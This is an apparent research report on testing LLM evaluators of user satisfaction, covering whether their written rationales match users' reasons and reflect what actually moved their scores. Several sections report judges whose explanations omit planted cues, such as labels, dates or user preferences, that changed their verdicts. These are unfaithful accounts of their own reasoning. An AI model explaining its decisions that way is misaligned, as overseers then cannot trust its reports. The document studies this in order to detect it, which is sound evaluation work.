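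The method also assumes that the confusion rates stay the same. If the assistant starts writing longer answers, the evaluator may use "detail" less often for every kind of complaint, and the corrected totals would wrongly suggest that what users want has changed. Error rates can vary widely. In the study of recommendations, the judge's error rate was 2% on a catalogue of films and 22% on Amazon products. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) notes that reusing confusion rates for a different model's responses relies on the same assumption. Lee and colleagues suggest separate matrices for groups such as short and long responses, though each matrix would then be based on fewer turns. Any change to the evaluator's prompt requires a new matrix, so a team should finish fixing the prompt before correcting the totals. Asking a few users for their reasons every month would show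 whether the old rates still hold.

Finally, the corrected shares leave out disliked turns that the evaluator labelled "satisfied". If 60 of the 120 such turns in the first month were "unusable" complaints, that reason made up 31% of all disliked turns, not 20%. The team can include the missed turns by adding "satisfied" to both the users' reasons and the evaluator's labels and solving for four shares instead of three. This also accounts for false alarms, but it needs a sample that includes turns users liked, and it can't recover complaints that the evaluator never detects. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), an automated check on conversations with a transaction assistant flagged nothing, so the correction estimated no defects, although human reviewers had confirmed 23.

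## Comparing written explanations with reasons that people wrote

An evaluator's written rationale can miss the user's complaint even when its label matches, as in the anniversary gift case. Corrected label totals don't show these mismatches, so to find them a team has to compare the evaluator's text with the user's own and decide when two differently worded texts give the same reason.

### Why similar wording is a poor test

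The simplest measures, such as BLEU and ROUGE, count the words or word sequences that two texts share. They can score texts low when their meanings match and high when their meanings conflict. The Lyon traveller's "€520, I said 400" shares no words with "The plan exceeds the budget", though both make the same complaint. "The plan costs more than €400" shares five of its six words with "The plan costs less than €400", which would be praise.

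Embedding measures such as BERTScore compare numerical representations of the texts, so they can detect that "exceeds the budget" and "too expensive" are related. But they tend to give higher scores to texts that share a topic, and a rationale about missing prices has much the same topic as a complaint about high prices. In *JUDGEBERT* (2025), a study of simplified legal sentences, BERTScore gave higher scores for preserving meaning than people did in 82% of cases.

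Word overlap also matches human judgment better in some evaluations than in others. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025) describes one evaluation in which the most common variant of ROUGE performed worst and another in which it performed best. Researchers still use both kinds of measure to compare explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), one group of models scored at most 10.6 out of 100 for word overlap with human explanations on one dataset. The models could have scored that low by giving different reasons or by giving the same reasons in other words.

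### Testing whether one text implies another

A language-inference model estimates whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "The hotel alone costs €450" implies "The plan costs more than €400", though the wording differs. Mikhailov and colleagues used such a model on PRIMEAPE, their collection of 2,205 comparisons between pairs of responses in seven languages. An annotator compared each pair on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, chose the better response or a tie on each, and wrote two or three sentences to justify each choice. Twelve LLM evaluators then judged the same pairs and wrote their own rationales.

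*Coverage* is the measure closest to reason agreement. The inference model estimates the probability that the evaluator's rationale implies each sentence of the human rationale, and coverage is the average of these probabilities. If a person wrote two sentences with probabilities of 90% and 10%, coverage would be 50%. *Support* is the average probability that the human rationale implies each sentence of the evaluator's rationale.

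The table compares rationales for verdicts that matched the annotator's with rationales for verdicts that didn't, when evaluators judged all five criteria in one answer. All measures run from 0 to 100.

| Measure | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap of words and letter sequences (chrF++) | 26.6 | 25.0 |
| Embedding similarity (LaBSE) | 62.3 | 54.4 |
| Coverage of the human rationale | 35.9 | 21.0 |
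| Support from the human rationale | 32.1 | 10.4 |
| Contradiction by the human rationale | 7.1 | 12.9 |

Word overlap barely distinguishes a rationale that argues for the annotator's choice from one that argues against it. The inference measures do better, but this is an easy test because people who prefer different responses will seldom give the same reasons. More strikingly, coverage was low even when the evaluator and the annotator agreed, averaging 36 in this setting and 39 when evaluators judged each criterion separately.

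These averages are hard to interpret as shares of reasons because Mikhailov and colleagues did not check coverage against people's judgments of whether two rationales shared a reason. Many of the human rationales, including 95% of those about safety, also explain a tie. A rationale such as "neither response is harmful" has little in common with a user's complaint.

The inference model also estimated which verdict each rationale implied. Even for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the most self-consistent evaluator, the implied verdict matched the annotator's only 58% of the time (weighting the three possible verdicts equally). Human readers inferred the evaluator's choice from 85% of the rationales for right verdicts and 87% of those for wrong ones, so the rationales were about equally coherent whether the verdict was right or wrong.

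From the same rationales for wrong verdicts, the inference model inferred the evaluator's choice in only 70% of cases and the correct choice in 14%, whereas readers inferred the correct choice in 2%. Its agreement with readers ranged from 54% on rationales by Qwen3-32B to 95% on those by Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Gemini's lead in self-consistency may partly reflect text that is easy for the inference model to process. The model was too unreliable to use in Yoruba, where it chose response A for all 13 human rationales stating that "Response B is the best in every respect". A team should therefore test the model on complaints in its users' language before relying on it.

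Asking for a rationale can also change the verdict. Mikhailov and colleagues had evaluators write the rationale first and measured accuracy with an F1 score averaged over the three verdicts. Rationales raised this score by 1.4 points when evaluators judged all the criteria together and lowered it by 1.5 points when they judged each criterion separately. All of the gain came from three small models, which gave a usable verdict more often when they also had to explain it. Six of the other nine models became less accurate. These mixed results are another reason for an evaluator to give its score first, as Wang and colleagues' evaluator does.

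### Matching reasons one at a time

One sentence can contain several reasons or none, which is a weakness of measuring coverage by sentence. MetaJudge, the method that Alibaba's Qwen team introduced in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, splits the text into reasons before comparing anything:

1. GPT-5 turns people's comments on two responses into a list of separate, concrete reasons.
2. The evaluator lists five reasons in order of importance and then chooses a response.
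3. Another model compares the lists and gives each human reason a match score from 0 (missing, contradicted or only vaguely mentioned) to 1 (fully matched).
4. Each of the evaluator's reasons can count towards only one human reason, so a broad remark such as "it ignores the instructions" cannot earn credit several times.

The result is *rationale consistency*, the average share of the human reasons that the evaluator recovers. For *N* comparisons,

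RC = (1/*N*) Σ (*S*ₖ / *n*ₖ),

where *n*ₖ is the number of human reasons in comparison *k*, and *S*ₖ is the highest total match score that any one-to-one pairing of the two lists can reach. This is a form of recall, so extra reasons don't lower it. The limit of five keeps evaluators from raising their scores with long lists.

In the researchers' main example, a user asks for "powerful ads for Tips, play your game in advance to relieve stress", with a "count limit 100". Response A has four slogans with hashtags, and response B has shorter ones, labeled in a heading as under 100 characters. The human experts preferred B, as did two OpenAI models, o3-mini and o3.

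| Human reason | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product, "Tips" | Missed | Found |
| A uses hashtags, which don't suit ads | Missed | Missed |
| A exceeds 100 characters | Missed | Found |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | Missed | Found |
| Rationale consistency | 0 of 4 | 3 of 4 |

Instead, o3-mini praised B for its emoji, its clearly separated options and its heading about the character limit. This came close to the human reason about length, but o3-mini relied on B's statement that it would keep to the limit and didn't check whether A exceeded it. A satisfaction evaluator would make a similar mistake if it accepted a travel plan headed "under €400" without adding up the prices.

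The Qwen team tested 19 models on 1,000 comparisons from HelpSteer3, a collection of expert preferences with written comments. Each comparison yielded 4.4 reasons on average, and the best models recovered only about 40% of the human reasons. Models that chose the preferred response about equally often still differed in rationale consistency, which was almost 50% lower for o3-mini than for o3.

The 40% figure needs a human baseline, because a second expert might not recover all of the first expert's reasons either. Research on peer review offers a rough comparison. In *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* (2023), two human reviewers of the same paper overlapped on about 29% of their comments in one set of papers and 35% in another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) found that one AI reviewer raised 27% of the human reviewers' criticisms,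 while three together raised 46%. A research paper has much more to criticise than a short advertisement, so two experts would probably overlap more on HelpSteer3. Still, these figures make 40% weaker evidence of bad reasoning.

The score also depends on the model that does the matching, which is instructed to prefer low scores. The Qwen team found that two matching models gave the evaluators almost identical scores (*R*² = 0.98). Evaluators also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing comparisons annotated by other people (rank correlation 0.85). These checks show that the measure is stable, but two models could make the same mistakes about which reasons match. Matching models also don't always agree this closely. In *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), the measured overlap between peer reviews ranged from 10.9% to 14.8% depending on which model grouped the claims.

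A less demanding test, using the same human comments, produced very different results. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang et al., 2026) used Gemini 3 Pro to merge the HelpSteer3 annotators' comments into one reference rationale. Gemini then identified the decisive factors in the reference and judged, yes or no, whether the evaluator's rationale captured them. The share of correct verdicts whose rationale failed this test ranged from 5.6% for Gemini 3 Pro itself to 59% for RRM-32B, a specialised judging model. It was 46% for Qwen3-8B, the model behind Wang and colleagues' satisfaction evaluator.

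Gemini 3 Pro gave the right reason for about 94% of its correct verdicts by one method, but recovered at most about 40% of the human reasons by the other. The gap is partly because Lai and colleagues count only correct verdicts and don't require every minor point. But Gemini had also written the references and marked the answers, which probably helped it. GPT-5 in its thinking mode, which recovered 11.7%, didn't have this advantage. A report that an evaluator "gives human reasons" therefore means little unless we know how many reasons it had to find and who judged whether they matched.

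### Training an evaluator on people's reasons

Training an evaluator only to choose the right response can make its reasons match human reasons less well. The Qwen team trained models on HelpSteer3 with two different rewards. One depended only on the verdict. The other multiplied the verdict reward, which was 0 or 1, by a reward for matching the human reasons, so a right verdict with no matching reason received no reward. Rationale consistency fell from 25% to 21% with the verdict-only reward and rose from 25% to 37% with the combined one.

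The reward for reasons also depended on their order. It used average precision, which adds up the precision at each position where a match occurs and divides the sum by the number of human reasons. Suppose two five-reason lists both match three of four human reasons. The list with its matches in the top three positions scores (1/1 + 2/2 + 3/3)/4 = 0.75, and the list with its matches in the last three scores (1/3 + 2/4 + 3/5)/4 = 0.36.

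The training rewarded rationale consistency, so a rise in it is unsurprising, and results on other tests are better evidence. Compared with training on verdicts alone, the combined reward raised the accuracy of the larger of two models from 84.9% to 87.1% on RM-Bench and from 75.7% to 82.0% on JudgeBench, which both test whether an evaluator chooses the better response. In a chat model trained using the evaluators, the combined reward also raised the score on creative writing from 62% to 69%. The gain on hard prompts, from 19% to 21%, was within the margin of error.

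However, the evaluators did not learn a general ability to reason like people. On the creative-writing comparisons, which came from outside the training data, rationale consistency rose only from 23.9% to 25.3%. Verdict-only training lowered it to 16.8%, so the main benefit there was avoiding that drop.

That damage resembles the lean towards "insufficient detail". Evaluators trained only on verdicts gave more generic reasons, such as "Response B is more detailed", and the share of their reasons that praised one response without comparing it to the other rose from 18% to 62%. Wang and colleagues gave their evaluator no extra training, so training on satisfaction scores can't have caused its lean. But training an evaluator only to predict users' scores could create the same problem.

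Rewarding only the reasons doesn't work either. When the Qwen team tried it, models gave verdicts that contradicted their own reasons. How the reasons are compared also matters. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) used the similarity between whole critiques as a reward and attributes unstable training to errors in this signal, which was about 86% accurate.

Written reasons are also expensive to collect. *EnGRICH* (2026) addresses this by turning human critiques into general criteria and applying them to comparisons that have only a verdict. This could help a product team with few written complaints. It suits general complaints, such as ignoring the stated budget, better than personal ones, such as one traveller's dislike of museums.

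### Coding both texts by theme

Another approach is to look for the same list of themes in both texts. *HEART* (Iyer, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) did this for 300 emotional-support conversations, in which someone describes a problem such as exhaustion or a conflict. People compared possible replies and explained their preferences in their own words, with no guidance on what to look for. LLM evaluators compared replies using a rubric with five dimensions, including empathy and attention to the details of the person's situation. *HEART* then mapped both sets of explanations to one list of themes, such as "names the feeling" and "offers a doable next step", and adjusted for the length and position of the replies.

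When people and evaluators preferred the same reply, they both mentioned or both omitted the same themes in 68% of cases. Iyer and colleagues call this substantial, given that the people had never seen the rubric. But shared omissions count as agreement, so a high rate can arise by chance. If people and evaluators each mentioned a theme in 20% of their explanations, independently, they would match in 0.2² + 0.8² = 68% of cases. The paper reports neither the frequency of each theme nor a correlation for each one, so it is unclear whether the 68% reflects any real similarity.

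There is stronger evidence that evaluators and people preferred the same replies. Evaluators agreed with people on 78.7% of comparisons, almost as often as people agreed with each other (79.5%). Agreement between evaluators and people fell to 61.3% on pairs where the human annotators had no clear consensus. When evaluators disagreed with people, the evaluators more often favoured warm, generic replies.

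Iyer and colleagues also report that people gave more weight to whether a reply fitted the person's situation and helped them take a next step, while evaluators weighted the five dimensions more evenly. Coding the explanations with a codebook may not reveal this difference, because both explanations might mention empathy and a next step even though each preference depended mainly on one of them.

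Comparing explanations by theme can also miss whether a theme counted for or against a response. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026), human and LLM reviewers discussed similar themes but used them differently to raise or lower a paper's score. For example, limited practical impact was more common among people's reasons for a lower score than among models' reasons. A codebook for a satisfaction study needs separate entries for "too little detail" and "too much detail", or opposite complaints will count as a match.

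### When the human reasons are a poor reference

An evaluator can give a good reason that differs from the person's own. People also give different reasons for the same answer in studies of language inference, where they decide whether one statement follows from another. In *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI* (2023), annotators chose the same answer for very different reasons on about 13% of items. *Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) found that people with similar reasoning chose the same answer more often than people with the same answer had similar reasoning.

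Even one person's reason can change while their answer stays the same. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) describes people who judged a statement against a text and then against a picture. Of the 391 pairs of judgments in which the answer stayed the same and the researchers could compare the reasons, the reason changed in 157 (40%). The figure would probably be lower elsewhere, because the researchers had selected items on which the pattern of disagreement between annotators shifted, and because the evidence had changed.

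Lai and colleagues accept that a strict comparison could penalise valid alternatives, but argue that this is a minor problem in practice because strong models rarely fail their test. This argument is weaker than it looks because Gemini 3 Pro wrote or assembled all the references, so other strong models may pass by emphasising the same things Gemini does. The argument would be more convincing if people who chose the same response independently gave the same decisive reason.

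This objection is a good reason not to call an evaluator's reasoning flawed merely because it differs from one expert's. The Qwen team describes models with accurate verdicts and low rationale consistency as showing "deceptive alignment", but some of those models may have given sound reasons that the annotators didn't write down. The objection matters much less when a team wants to know what users complain about, because then only the user's own reason counts.

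People also leave reasons out, and preparing the data can remove more. MetaJudge's instructions for splitting comments exclude praise, contradictions and anything subjective or vague. "It felt cold" would probably be removed, even if it was why a user gave a score of 2. The remaining reasons from three annotators are then merged into a list that a model can check, but it's possible that no single person had all the reasons on it.

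Finally, most of these annotators were not the people who needed the answer. In the advertisement example, the user gave a "count limit 100" without a unit, and the experts took it to mean characters. The four slogans in response A total about 65 words, so if the user meant words, A was within the limit and one of the four reference reasons was wrong. Only the user could confirm which unit was meant. The people who judged replies in HEART were also not the ones seeking support.

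### Adapting the methods to one user's complaint

A dissatisfied user often gives one reason, so the main question is whether the evaluator named it. Recall over several reasons can fail to show this. Suppose the Lyon traveller complains mainly about the budget but also mentions dull restaurants and a badly located hotel. An evaluator that finds only the two minor complaints has a recall of 67%, while one that finds only the budget complaint has 33%. Recall has the same problem in the advertisement example, where one of the three reasons that o3 recovered, the missing idea of playing in advance, counts against the response o3 chose and so can't explain the choice.

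A team adapting MetaJudge would use the complaint that the user marked as most important, in the user's own words, even if it is vague. The evaluator would list its reasons in order, and the team would record the position of the first match. With a single human reason, average precision is 1 divided by that position. If the user complained about the budget and the evaluator lists it third, after missing train times and a thin choice of restaurants, recall is 100% but average precision is 33%. The team should also report how often the user's complaint comes first, because an evaluator that gives only one reason will usually give the one it would list first.

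Lai and colleagues' yes-or-no check suits an evaluator that writes a short paragraph instead of a list. The user's complaint would replace the model-written reference, and the matching model would decide whether the paragraph identifies that complaint as the main problem. A passing mention in a paragraph that is mostly about something else should not count.

An inference model can only be applied to full statements, so someone first has to rewrite "€520, I said 400" as, for example, "The plan costs more than the user's €400 budget". Coverage is the probability that the evaluator's rationale implies this statement. Support is less useful here, because the evaluator may correctly mention other flaws that the user didn't write down. Coverage can't distinguish the main complaint from an aside, so it is better for finding doubtful cases than for producing the final figure.

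Coders would use a codebook to assign a theme to each user's main complaint and to the main point of each rationale, without seeing the other text. The results would fit into a confusion matrix like the one for reason labels and would also reveal rationales that don't match their own labels. Themes that neither text mentions should not count as agreement. Otherwise, with 20 themes, a user's complaint only about the budget and a rationale only about timetables would score 90% agreement because both omit the other 18 themes.

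Generic rationales can inflate the match rate whichever method a team chooses. To check for this, the team can pair each complaint with the evaluator's rationale for a response that another user received on a similar task. If the matching model accepts 50 of 100 real pairs and 30 of 100 shuffled ones, much of the apparent agreement comes from complaints that fit almost any travel plan. Even a good evaluator will have a shuffled rate above zero because some users share complaints, but that rate is a better baseline than assuming that every match is informative.

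People should also check a sample of the matching model's matches and rejections without knowing which pairs are real. If the model's error rates are known, the correction for label totals can also adjust the overall match rate, as *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* does for overlapping criticisms. Running the model on complaints that the same users wrote on two occasions gives an upper reference point, as repeated choices do for reason labels.

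## Testing whether the explanation reflects what moved the score

As the Lyon examples showed, a rationale can name the user's reason without being faithful to what produced the score, and the reverse can also happen. An evaluator with a user memory could easily make the first mistake. If the memory records that the traveller often objects to prices, the evaluator may cite the budget regardless of what lowered the score.

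To find out whether an evaluator's explanation reflects what moved its score, a team has to change the response and see what happens to the score. Comparing the explanation with the user's stated reasons can't show this.

### The repair test

In the repair test, someone writes two new versions of the response, one that fixes only the flaw named in the evaluator's rationale and one that fixes only the problem the user complained about. The evaluator then scores the original and both repaired versions with the same prompt, conversation and user memory. If the flaw named in the rationale lowered the original score, fixing it should raise the score.

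Adding train times also makes the plan longer, and some evaluators reward length. The test therefore needs a control version that adds about as much text without fixing anything.

In this invented example, three evaluators give the Lyon plan a low score and the same stated reason, that it lacks timetables. Each figure is the average of ten runs.

| Version of the plan | Evaluator A | Evaluator B | Evaluator C |
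|---|---|---|---|
| Original (€520, no train times) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Train times added, still €520 | 3.4 | 2.2 | 3.3 |
| Cost cut to €390, still no train times | 2.2 | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| Irrelevant sentences added | 2.2 | 2.1 | 3.2 |

Evaluator A's rationale is faithful, because adding train times raises its score by 1.3 points, while adding irrelevant text raises it by only 0.1. However, the rationale misses the user's reason, and the evaluator's score hardly responds to the budget. Evaluator B's rationale is unfaithful, but the evaluator's score depends on the budget, as the user's did, so a team could reasonably use its scores and ignore its explanations. Evaluator C's rationale is also unfaithful, since any extra text raises its score, and it would have looked like Evaluator A without the irrelevant-text control.

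To test an evaluator over many responses, a team can subtract the control's gain from the gain for each repair. Suppose that on 100 turns where the flaw in the evaluator's rationale differs from the user's complaint, repairing the flaw in the rationale raises the score by 0.5 points on average, repairing the user's complaint raises it by 0.9, and the control, adding irrelevant text, raises it by 0.3. The net gains are 0.2 and 0.6, so the evaluator responds three times as strongly to repairs of the users' complaints as to repairs of the flaws in its rationales. Averages can hide differences between turns, so the team should also report how often each repair raised the score more than the control did.

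An unchanged score doesn't always mean the rationale was wrong. If two flaws are each enough to hold the score at 2, like the two grounds for refusal in Arunkumar's housing example, repairing only one won't change the score. Scoring a version with both repaired would reveal this. A five-point scale can also hide an improvement from a weak 2 to a strong 2. Averaging repeated runs helps if the evaluator's output varies. Weighting each possible score by the probability the model gives it also helps, where those probabilities are available.

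Herrewijnen and colleagues doubt that tests of this kind suit language models at all, because a model can give different answers to identical inputs or change its answer over a missing comma. Edited text may also carry traces that influence the evaluator, for example if a model from its own family wrote the edit. These problems justify repeated runs, several controls, and edits written by a person or an unrelated model, but they don't seem a good reason to abandon the test. If a difference persists across many responses and exceeds the controls, it is hard to attribute to random variation or trivial changes in the text.

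The team should also read the new rationales. If a rationale still cites missing train times after someone has added them, it doesn't describe the revised response.

### Evaluators that miss relevant changes

Some evaluators barely respond to repairs of any kind. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, tested seven LLM judges on detecting whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. They edited some claims to be broader or firmer, for instance by removing "may" or extending a result to a wider population. In other edits, they changed only the formatting, tone or word order. Three annotators, who didn't know which sentence had been edited, decided whether each edit changed what the sentence claimed. Their majority verdicts left 246 edits that changed the claim and 96 that didn't.

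The judges graded each sentence, with a cut-off chosen for each judge to keep its verdict stable on at least 90% of the irrelevant edits. On average, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of irrelevant edits but changed it on only 31.9% of relevant ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its verdict on the largest share of relevant edits, at 56.1%, and Llama 4 Scout on the smallest, at 9.3%. The judges changed their verdict on 44.5% of the edits that strengthened a quantifier but only 21% of those that removed a hedge.

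These figures don't predict how an evaluator would respond to a repaired travel plan, because a missing "may" is much easier to overlook than a new timetable. A looser cut-off would also have caught more relevant edits but reduced stability. More importantly, the results show that stability and sensitivity are separate. A useless judge could be perfectly stable by never changing its verdict, or perfectly sensitive by changing it after every edit, so anyone running a repair test has to report the control results next to the repair results.

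The study also shows how hard it is to write a neutral control. The researchers tried padding sentences with filler, but the model that wrote it kept adding phrases such as "as is well known", which make a claim sound firmer. In one batch of 46 items meant to leave the claim unchanged, most annotators saw a change in 67.4% of the items. Automatic filtering reduced this to 10.9%, but the annotators still disagreed so often that the researchers dropped both controls that changed length. The 94.5% therefore does not measure stability when text gets longer. Irrelevant sentences in a travel plan need the same human check, since a paragraph about Lyon's history might please some travellers.

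Evaluators can also fail to respond to larger changes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports an experiment in which responses were rewritten so that the opposite verdict should apply, while the conversation and scoring criterion stayed the same. The judge reversed its verdict in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The paper acknowledges that ambiguous criteria and faulty rewrites may account for some of the failures. An evaluator with such results needs better scoring before better explanations, because a rationale about the response can't be faithful if the response hardly affects the score.

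### Changing only a label

The repair test changes something that should matter. The opposite approach is to hold the text fixed and change something that shouldn't matter, which is the method of *Faithful or Fabricated?* Its target is *cue invariance*, meaning that irrelevant information affects neither the verdict nor the explanation. If *r* is the verdict, *e* the explanation, *X* the texts and *C* the irrelevant cue, a cue-invariant judge satisfies

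Pr(*r* | *X*, *C*) = Pr(*r* | *X*) and E[φ(*e*) | *X*, *C*] = E[φ(*e*) | *X*],

where φ is any measurable property of the explanation.

Five open-weight models with seven to nine billion parameters compared pairs of summaries, using a new collection of 1,000 summaries. In most of the experiments, both summaries in a pair were paraphrases by the same language model, so there was little reason to prefer either. Two annotators checked 100 pairs and called 94 and 92 of them ties. The judges saw each pair under five conditions:

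- *Blind*: no labels.
- *Truth*: one summary carries the label "LLM" and the other a label for older, non-LLM software.
- *Flip*: the two labels change places.
- *Placebo*: the summaries carry credible-looking badges that contain no information.
- *Reveal-after*: the judge decides under the flipped labels, then sees the original labels and can revise its verdict.

The table shows how many times out of 1,000 each judge chose summary 1 when asked for a direct verdict.

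| Judge | Blind | Truth | Flip | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 540 | 1,000 | 800 | 960 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 470 | 860 | 760 | 680 |
| Mistral 7B | 550 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 460 | 750 | 750 | 230 |
| Zephyr 7B | 510 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 920 |

Adding the labels moved verdicts by 29 to 49 percentage points, even though the texts stayed the same. In the reveal-after condition, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. Making a summary wordier or more confident in tone also changed both verdicts and explanations.

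A simple preference for the label "LLM" can't explain these results, because the judges still favoured summary 1 after the labels were swapped. The paper's main measures are above zero only when verdicts move towards the summary with the favoured label. Label-directed shift is max(0, *p*ₗ − *p*₀), where *p*₀ is the share of verdicts for that summary without labels and *p*ₗ is the share with labels. Label anchoring divides this shift by the total movement towards either summary or a tie. Both are about zero in the flip condition, although verdicts moved by 26 to 49 points, because they moved away from the favoured label. A team that borrows the test should count movement in every direction.

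The evidence about explanations is weaker. For pairs where the verdict stayed the same, the researchers compared the explanations given with and without labels. They define drift as (1 − cos)/2, where cos is the cosine similarity of the two texts' embeddings, and report averages of 0.75 to 0.81. That formula would put the average similarity at about −0.5 or lower, which is very unusual for two texts on the same subject. The reported figures may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably, which the paper also defines. Either way, the wording of an explanation can change without its reasons changing.

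Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, tested explanations more directly by adding invented labels to texts, such as a date or the author's education, and counting how often the explanations mentioned them. Six LLM judges compared 100 pairs of factual answers and 100 pairs of creative texts. Swapping the dates "1950" and "2025" shifted GPT-4o's choices between factual answers by 30 points and Claude 3 Haiku's choices between creative texts by 71 points. Neither judge mentioned the date in any explanation. If they had mentioned it whenever it affected their choice, it would have appeared in many explanations.

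Two of the judges, Gemma 3 27B and Qwen3 235B, mentioned the dates more often, in 46% and 57% of their explanations of factual verdicts, but the dates still shifted their choices by 37 and 32 points. On creative texts, they mentioned the dates in only 0% and 5% of explanations. Some of these models are fairly old, but newer ones won't necessarily do better. A satisfaction team can run the same kind of check by labelling a response with different assistants' names and, whenever the score changes, seeing whether the rationale mentions the name.

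### Writing the evidence before the score

*Faithful or Fabricated?* also tests a remedy called Proof-Before-Preference. The judge first writes notes on each summary's accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency, quoting the passages that support them, without giving a verdict. It then scores each summary from 0 to 5 on each criterion using only these notes, which it can no longer change, and adds up the scores to reach a verdict. Its justification must also refer to the notes.

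With this procedure, the judges rated 82% to 94% of pairs as ties without labels, and almost the same share with labels. Gemma, for instance, gave 937 ties without labels, 925 with them and 923 with the labels swapped. After giving their verdicts, the judges were shown the original labels and changed only 5% to 22% of the verdicts.

Fixing the notes seems to matter more than listing criteria. When the judges had to consider the same four criteria without fixed notes, they called 71% to 84% of pairs ties in the blind condition, but only 8% to 22% once the labels appeared. However, a judge that called every pair a tie would pass this test perfectly, so fixing the notes also needs a sensitivity test like the one Chen and colleagues used. The paper describes cue invariance as necessary but not sufficient, and reports no confidence intervals or repeated runs.

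For the Lyon plan, the notes might quote "no more than €400" from the request and the €520 total from the response. A separate call to the model could then produce the score from the notes alone. This would be stricter than the published prompt, which includes the summaries and their labels and relies on the judge to follow an instruction to ignore them. Faithfulness could also be tested by deleting the note about the budget and checking whether the score rises.

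The notes could still be selective. An evaluator inclined to mark the plan down for brevity might fill them with details the plan lacks, and a problem it left out, such as a curt tone, could no longer affect the score. Writing the notes first may also reduce accuracy, since Zhang and colleagues got the most accurate verdicts in most settings when the verdict came first, as it does in Wang and colleagues' evaluator. A team should compare the accuracy of both orders before changing its prompt.

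### Arguing both ways from one history

An evaluator that has detailed information about a user may be able to justify any score. Netflix researchers Ziabari, Chan and colleagues (2026) found this problem in *From Prompting to Behavioral Alignment*, when they used a language model to predict whether someone would play a title from a recommended row or skip the row. They gave the model the user's viewing history and the row, and asked it to argue for both "play" and "skip". After they removed every pair of arguments that contained a false claim about the titles or the user, 960 of the 1,246 pairs remained.

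Both arguments in each surviving pair rested on real evidence, though only one matched what the user did. In 916 of the 960, the disagreement fitted one or more of four trade-offs:

- recent viewing or long-term taste
- the user's full range of tastes or one part of it
- popular titles or niche ones
- new interests or familiar ones

In one case, the user played something from the row. The argument for "play" was that the user was interested in fantasy and had watched one title almost to the end. The argument for "skip" was that the same user preferred action and that the darker recommendations didn't fit.

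The result shows that a grounded and persuasive rationale is weak evidence of what a user will do. It doesn't show that the model would normally invent a justification, because the model was asked for both arguments. Such a rationale is also weak evidence of the satisfaction score a user would give. An evaluator could defend a 4 for the Lyon plan by citing its well-chosen restaurants, or a 2 by citing its missing train times, without a false statement in either rationale, so checking for fabricated flaws would not reveal which score the user would give.

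Changing the prompt helped little. Asking the model to weigh both sides before deciding raised macro-F1, the average F1 score for "play" and "skip", by less than 1% over a simple yes-or-no question. Training helped much more. A larger model wrote a rationale for each outcome, and the researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B on the rationales that matched what users did. They then trained it to prefer those rationales over those for the opposite outcome. Macro-F1 rose by 32.19% relative to the untrained model with the simple question, matching the system Netflix already used for this purpose.

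Most of that gain did not depend on rationales, because the same training without them raised macro-F1 by 30.58%. The training also relied on users' behaviour, not their stated reasons. The larger model was given the outcome and generated a rationale for it, which nobody asked the users to confirm. If someone skipped a row of thrillers because a child was in the room, the trained model would have learned to attribute the skip to that person's taste. A team that wants users' own reasons would have to train on rationales that users had confirmed.

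A different approach is to reward the quality of the argument. *Judging the Justification* (2026) scores rationales on soundness, coverage and decisiveness, and checks these scores by editing about 2,000 judgments. For example, adding true but irrelevant details should not lower the score. The scores test whether a rationale makes a good case for the verdict, but the Netflix pairs show that a model can do this regardless of what led the model to it.

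### Does an omission prove unfaithfulness?

Much of the evidence against the faithfulness of written reasoning comes from studies that add a hint to a question, such as a line saying that a professor favours answer B. The researcher picks out the cases where the model switches to B and counts the model's reasoning as unfaithful if it doesn't mention the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a 2025 evaluation in which mention rates were as low as 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. In another study it cites, DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

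The planted information most like a satisfaction evaluator's memory is a user's preferences. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, gave 15 open-weight models information about a user's politics, expertise or ethical views, then asked a question on which the user's leaning might affect the answer. They measured how often the answer followed the preference and how often the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor it. The share of all answers that followed the preference silently is

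UAR = CFR × (1 − VCR),

where CFR is the share of answers that followed the preference and VCR is the share of those where the reasoning recorded the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and the reasoning records the decision in 40% of those, 30% of all answers follow it silently.

Every model recorded the decision less often when it had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails, than when it read a summary. Every model also recorded it less often when the information came from a tool than when it was in the user's message. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning did not reliably remove the difference between tools and messages. Wang and colleagues' evaluator reads a written summary of the user in its prompt, which is close to the setup in which models recorded the decision most often. An evaluator that searches old chats with a tool might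 record it less often. A satisfaction evaluator should tailor its score to the user, but an engineer still needs to know when a remembered preference has decided the score.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025) reply in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that an explanation that leaves out a hint may be incomplete without being unfaithful, because a few sentences can't record everything that influenced a model's answer. They support this with two experiments.

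One experiment sampled the reasoning many times and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* samples would mention the hint. With a professor's hint, this chance reached nearly 90% for Gemma 3 4B at *k* = 16 but stayed below 50% for two other small models. It barely rose for these models when the hint was hidden in metadata or formatting. Even when the chance is near 90%, someone reading a single explanation may usually see no mention of the hint. If each sample independently had a 13% chance of mentioning it, the chance of at least one mention in 16 would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶ = 89%.

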